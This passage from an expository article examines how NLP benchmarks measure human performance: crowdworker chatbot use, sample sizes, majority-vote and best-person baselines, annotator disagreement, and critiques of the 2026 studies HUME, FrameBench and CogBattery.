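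*GAIN* gave people the same instructions as the models and changed only the format of the answer. Other differences are harder to remove. For example, GLUE's workers practised on 20 examples, while the models learned from full training sets. The purpose of a comparison can justify such a gap. A company choosing between a fine-tuned model and its own staff should test the model as trained, because that is the model it would use.

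### Effort, and answers from chatbots

Researchers can check whether participants are making an effort. *GAIN* included dummy scenarios that told workers which answer to choose. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (2026) recruited 480 native speakers, 40 for each language, and replaced 39 people who left answers incomplete, failed attention checks or had unusual response times, such as less than a second.

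Attention checks may not catch workers who ask a chatbot for the answers. For *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), Xu and Malkin surveyed 250 people in total and found signs of AI help in fewer than 10% of responses on the platform Prolific but more than 80% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Measures such as asking people not to use AI or disabling copy and paste reduced AI use but did not necessarily improve the data. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026), 44% of 155 researchers reported seeing AI use in data they had crowdsourced.

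These figures come from surveys and written answers, and people may have less reason to use a chatbot when they only have to click a label. But even moderate chatbot use would distort a baseline. If people score 80% unaided, and 30% of them submit answers from a model that scores 95%, the "human" score is 84.5%. The choice of platform can therefore matter as much as the pay. Xu and Malkin recommend recording keystrokes.

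### How many people and how many items

The GLUE and SuperGLUE studies hired many workers but reported one human score per task, which hides how much people differ. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026), 46 people each played 100 rounds of a game in which random guessing succeeds 25% of the time. Their success rates ranged from about 37% to 77%. Luck alone would spread the scores of 46 equally able players over only about 20 percentage points, so much of that range reflects real differences between people.

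This affects how researchers should spend their budget. Let *P* people answer the same *I* items, let σ_P be the standard deviation of people's abilities and let σ_I be that of the items' difficulty. Leaving out a smaller term for chance slips, the standard error of the average score is about

$$\mathrm{SE} \approx \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_P^2}{P}+\frac{\sigma_I^2}{I}}$$

With five people, 500 items, σ_P = 8 points and σ_I = 25 points, the standard error is 3.7 points. Doubling the number of items barely changes it, but doubling the number of people reduces it to 2.8 points. A confidence interval based only on the number of items would miss most of this uncertainty.

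### Three human scores from five people

Even a well-run study doesn't yield a single level of human performance. Suppose five people answer ten yes-or-no questions. In the table, ✓ marks a right answer and ✗ a wrong one.

| Person | Items 1–4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | all ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | 90% |
| Ben | all ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | 80% |
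| Chloe | all ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | 80% |
| Dev | all ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | 70% |
| Eva | all ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | 60% |
| Majority vote | all ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | 80% |

The average person scores 76%, the majority vote 80% and the best person 90%. On a longer test with the same three human scores, a model at 78% would beat only the average person, while a model at 85% would also beat the majority vote but not the best person.

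Voting corrects Eva's error on item 5, because the other four outvote her. It doesn't help on item 10, where four of the five make the same mistake and only Dev, one of the weaker performers, is right. Voting therefore helps less when people often make the same mistakes.

The best person's score is also biased upward. If five people are equally good, and each has an 80% chance of getting any item right, the highest of their five scores on a 100-item test will be about 85% on average, with the extra five points due to luck. Researchers who want a best-person baseline should pick the person on one set of items and measure that person's score on another.

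The average person is the natural comparison for a model that would replace a single worker. A majority vote suits a job that a panel now does. A claim that a model is superhuman should be tested against the best people or experts. If researchers release each person's answers, readers can calculate whichever score they need. For WiC, for example, SuperGLUE used an average of individuals, but readers with the individual answers could calculate a majority vote.

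### When people disagree about the label

All three scores rest on the assumption that every item has one right answer. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) tested that assumption in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, using 500 sentence pairs from five inference datasets. Fifty people rated each pair by moving a slider between "definitely not true" and "definitely true". Removing unreliable raters left 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

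If disagreement were only noise, the ratings for a pair would cluster around a single value. For each pair, the researchers set aside ten ratings and fitted two models to the rest, one with a single bell curve and one that could use several. They then checked which model better predicted those ten. Most pairs had a single cluster, but about 20% had a substantial second one. People disagreed, for example, about whether swatting something has to be forceful. Collecting more ratings for these pairs would measure the split more accurately but wouldn't remove it.

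In a separate experiment, the variance of the ratings rose with more context, from 0.34 for single words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for sentences with a full paragraph of context. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski acknowledge that some of that increase may come from the effort of reading more text.

They also turned the new ratings into ordinary labels and compared these labels with the datasets' own and with the predictions of BERT models fine-tuned separately on each dataset.

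| Dataset | New majority against original labels | BERT against original labels | BERT against new majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 79.0% | 89.0% | 83.0% |
| MNLI | 70.7% | 81.8% | 68.7% |
| DNC (mostly built from templates) | 78.0% | 90.0% | 80.0% |
| JOCI (common-sense inferences) | 65.1% | 69.8% | 58.1% |
| RTE2 (an early version of RTE) | 69.0% | 46.0% | 47.0% |

On an MNLI leaderboard that used the original labels, BERT would score 11 points higher than a large new group of people. But BERT agreed with the new group's majority 13 points less often than with the original labels, so part of its lead must come from having learned how the original annotators used the labels. The slider exaggerates the effect somewhat because the researchers had to choose where "neutral" begins and ends. Each figure is also based on at most 100 pairs.

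*What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions* (2020) likewise treats disagreement as a property of the population rather than a fault in the annotation. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) looks for the source of disagreement in ambiguous sentences and proposes detecting the ambiguity before choosing a label.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski prefer to score models on how well they predict the full distribution of people's labels. One such score is cross-entropy, the loss that fine-tuning minimises, averaged over everyone's labels instead of computed from the gold label alone. If 60% of people choose "entailment" and 40% choose "neutral", a model that gives those same probabilities has a cross-entropy of 0.67, while one that puts 99% on entailment and 1% on neutral has 1.85. Accuracy would rate the two equally. BERT's probabilities matched the distribution poorly even on pairs where it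 chose the most popular label, so training on majority labels had not taught it which pairs people disagree on.

### Agreement is not a ceiling

A model can score higher than the rate at which two annotators agree, although researchers often treat that rate as the maximum. Suppose each person independently labels an item "positive" with probability *p*. Two people then agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. A model that always gives the more likely label matches a given person with probability $\max(p, 1-p)$, which is never smaller. If *p* is 0.8, two people agree 68% of the time, but the model matches each of them 80% of the time.

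Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, confirmed in simulations that a model can agree with annotators more than they agree with each other. They trained a simple classifier on 1,000 noisy labels from two simulated annotators. The classifier had an average F1 of 0.67 against the annotators, compared with 0.58 between the annotators themselves, because training had averaged out much of their noise. Richie and colleagues also cite an earlier review that found 20 real systems with scores above human agreement. Low agreement still tends to go with low model scores, and a model that lacks information the annotators use can easily score below them.

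Agreement between people can also differ from their accuracy. If two people each get 90% of two-label items right and make their mistakes independently, they agree on 82%. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) considers how to estimate accuracy from agreement when researchers can observe only the agreement. Shared mistakes complicate this, because they raise agreement without raising accuracy. On GLUE's duplicate-question task, all five workers sometimes agreed on an answer that the dataset counted as wrong.

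A model that exceeds human agreement isn't necessarily better than people. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people and an AI judge graded 168 images. Pairs of people gave the same grade 57.6% of the time on average, while the judge matched the majority grade 67.9% of the time. That comparison favours the judge, because a majority grade is less noisy than one person's grade. When compared with individuals, the judge was about as reliable as another person, since its average chance-corrected agreement with them was 0.56 and their average agreement with each other was 0.53.

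*Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) recommends reporting confidence intervals for agreement and examining the pattern of disagreements. Two annotators who differ because one is stricter need a different remedy from two who read the question differently.

### Three baselines from 2026

Recent studies meet some of the requirements and miss others.

| Study | Who the people were | Did they answer the models' items? | Main weakness |
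|---|---|---|---|
| *HUME* | Co-authors, one or two per task | Yes | Very few people and items |
| *FrameBench* | Three native speakers per language | Yes | The same people's answers decided which items to keep |
| *CogBattery* | Participants in earlier studies | Usually not in the same form | Different test conditions |

*HUME* (El Assadi, Chung and colleagues, 2026) compared people with 13 embedding models on the same items, using the same scoring. Embedding models turn texts into lists of numbers, with similar texts getting similar numbers, so they can search, sort and group documents. People averaged 77.6 over 26 combinations of task and language, and the best model averaged 80.1. The study also reports confidence intervals.

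It also discloses that its annotators were co-authors, all male, aged 20 to 35 and experienced in the field. English tasks had two annotators and tasks in other languages had one, with 20 to 50 items per task. On Arabic sentiment, the annotator scored 95.0% (38 of 40 items) and the best model scored 77.5%. A standard 95% interval for 38 out of 40 runs from about 83% to 99%, so the model fell short of this annotator. But the interval can't be used to estimate how other Arabic speakers would have done.

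El Assadi and colleagues argue that models tend to look superhuman where people agree least, because they reproduce arbitrary patterns in the labels. On a task that involved grouping research papers by subject, the two annotators agreed no more than chance would predict and scored 49.2, while the best model scored 84.6. The explanation is plausible for this task because papers that span several subjects have no single right group. But simulations by Richie and colleagues suggest that a model can also beat noisy annotators by averaging out their errors. A model's win on a low-agreement task is therefore a reason to inspect the labels, but it doesn't prove that they are bad.

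The figures for emotion are harder to interpret. The paper compares a human score of 45.8% with a model score of 87.1%, but its results table gives 87.1% as the best model's average over four English classification tasks. The gap on emotion alone may be quite different.

*FrameBench* (Yano and Sasano, 2026) tests whether models can tell apart different uses of a verb. "He left the bank after talking with a friend" describes walking out of a building, while "He left the bank at the age of sixty" describes quitting a job. Three native speakers per language checked the items, and Yano and Sasano kept only those that at least two answered correctly and at least two found acceptable. They then used the same answers to calculate the human scores, 96.3% in English and 94.9% in Japanese, which they warn may be too high.

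Selection alone can raise human scores substantially. Suppose three people each have an 80% chance of getting any item right, and the researchers keep only the items that at least two of them get right. On those items, the three will average 85.7%, even though their ability hasn't changed. In *FrameBench*, an annotator had to get two questions right to be correct on an item. By that count, the English annotators were right 89.4% of the time on all 731 items and 93.8% of the time on the 599 that remained after filtering. Some of the increase is legitimate, because the filter also removed faulty items.

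Several models still beat the human scores, including Gemini 3.1 Pro with 99.3% in English. The inflated baseline makes that result more convincing as a comparison with the average of these three people. But the models would lose to the three people's majority vote, which would score 100% because the filter kept only items that at least two of them answered correctly.

*GAIN* avoided the problem by using different people to check the items and to provide the baseline. Seven workers judged each of its 1,200 scenarios.

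*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 54 open models on text versions of 13 psychology tasks and compared the number and kinds of errors they made with published human data. In one task, the participant reads a series of letters and has to say when a letter matches the one two places earlier. Both people and models gave more false alarms for lures, which are letters chosen to be confusing, than for ordinary letters. But the models gave false alarms on 32.8% of the ordinary letters, compared with 7.1% for people. A study that checked only whether lures caused more false alarms would have missed this difference and found the models humanlike.

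Hou and colleagues didn't test people on the text versions, so differences in the task may account for part of the gap. The models could still see the earlier letters, which should have made the task easier, but they had no practice. As with the nested sentences, some models may have misunderstood what to do. Almost all of them also had to answer without reasoning first, and only the three that could reason were better than people at telling real matches from lures.

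The comparison also depended on how the models' confidence was measured. The confidence that models stated in words or numbers separated right from wrong answers less well than people's confidence did, but the models' internal probabilities did about as well as people. The models' stated confidence therefore left out some of the information they had.

*CogBattery* also shows why the uncertainty of the human score matters. 104 of its confidence intervals excluded a difference of zero when the human averages were treated as exact. Nine of these no longer did after Hou and colleagues added the sampling error in the human data.

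### What a modest baseline can support

A benchmark team may be able to afford a few annotators but not a psychology experiment, and specialists such as doctors are expensive. For simple tasks, though, the cost can be small. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski paid $0.30 for each set of 20 judgements, so the 25,000 ratings for their main experiment cost about $375 before fees. At nine seconds a rating, roughly the pace of the crowdworkers on HANS, that works out to about $6 an hour. Paying $20 an hour would have raised the cost to about $1,250.

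How a team spreads its ratings across items can matter more than how many ratings it collects. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* describes simulations based on five datasets of ratings, mostly about offensive or unsafe text. About 1,000 ratings were often enough to compare two models reliably. Many items with a few ratings each worked best for matching the majority label, while measuring the spread of opinion took fewer items but usually more than ten raters per item. The simulations compared models with each other, so comparing models with people may require a different split.

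A small baseline can still be useful if its description is precise. "Two researchers in the field averaged 70% on 48 items" supports a modest conclusion, but shortening it to "human performance: 70%" may lead readers to a much broader one. It takes little effort to report who took part, what they were told and how their answers were combined, and a checklist like that of Wei and colleagues makes these details harder to forget.

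A good description can't correct a bias, however. Yano and Sasano warn readers which way their human score probably errs, but don't say by how much. Three new annotators per language could have given a rough estimate of the error by annotating 100 of the remaining items.
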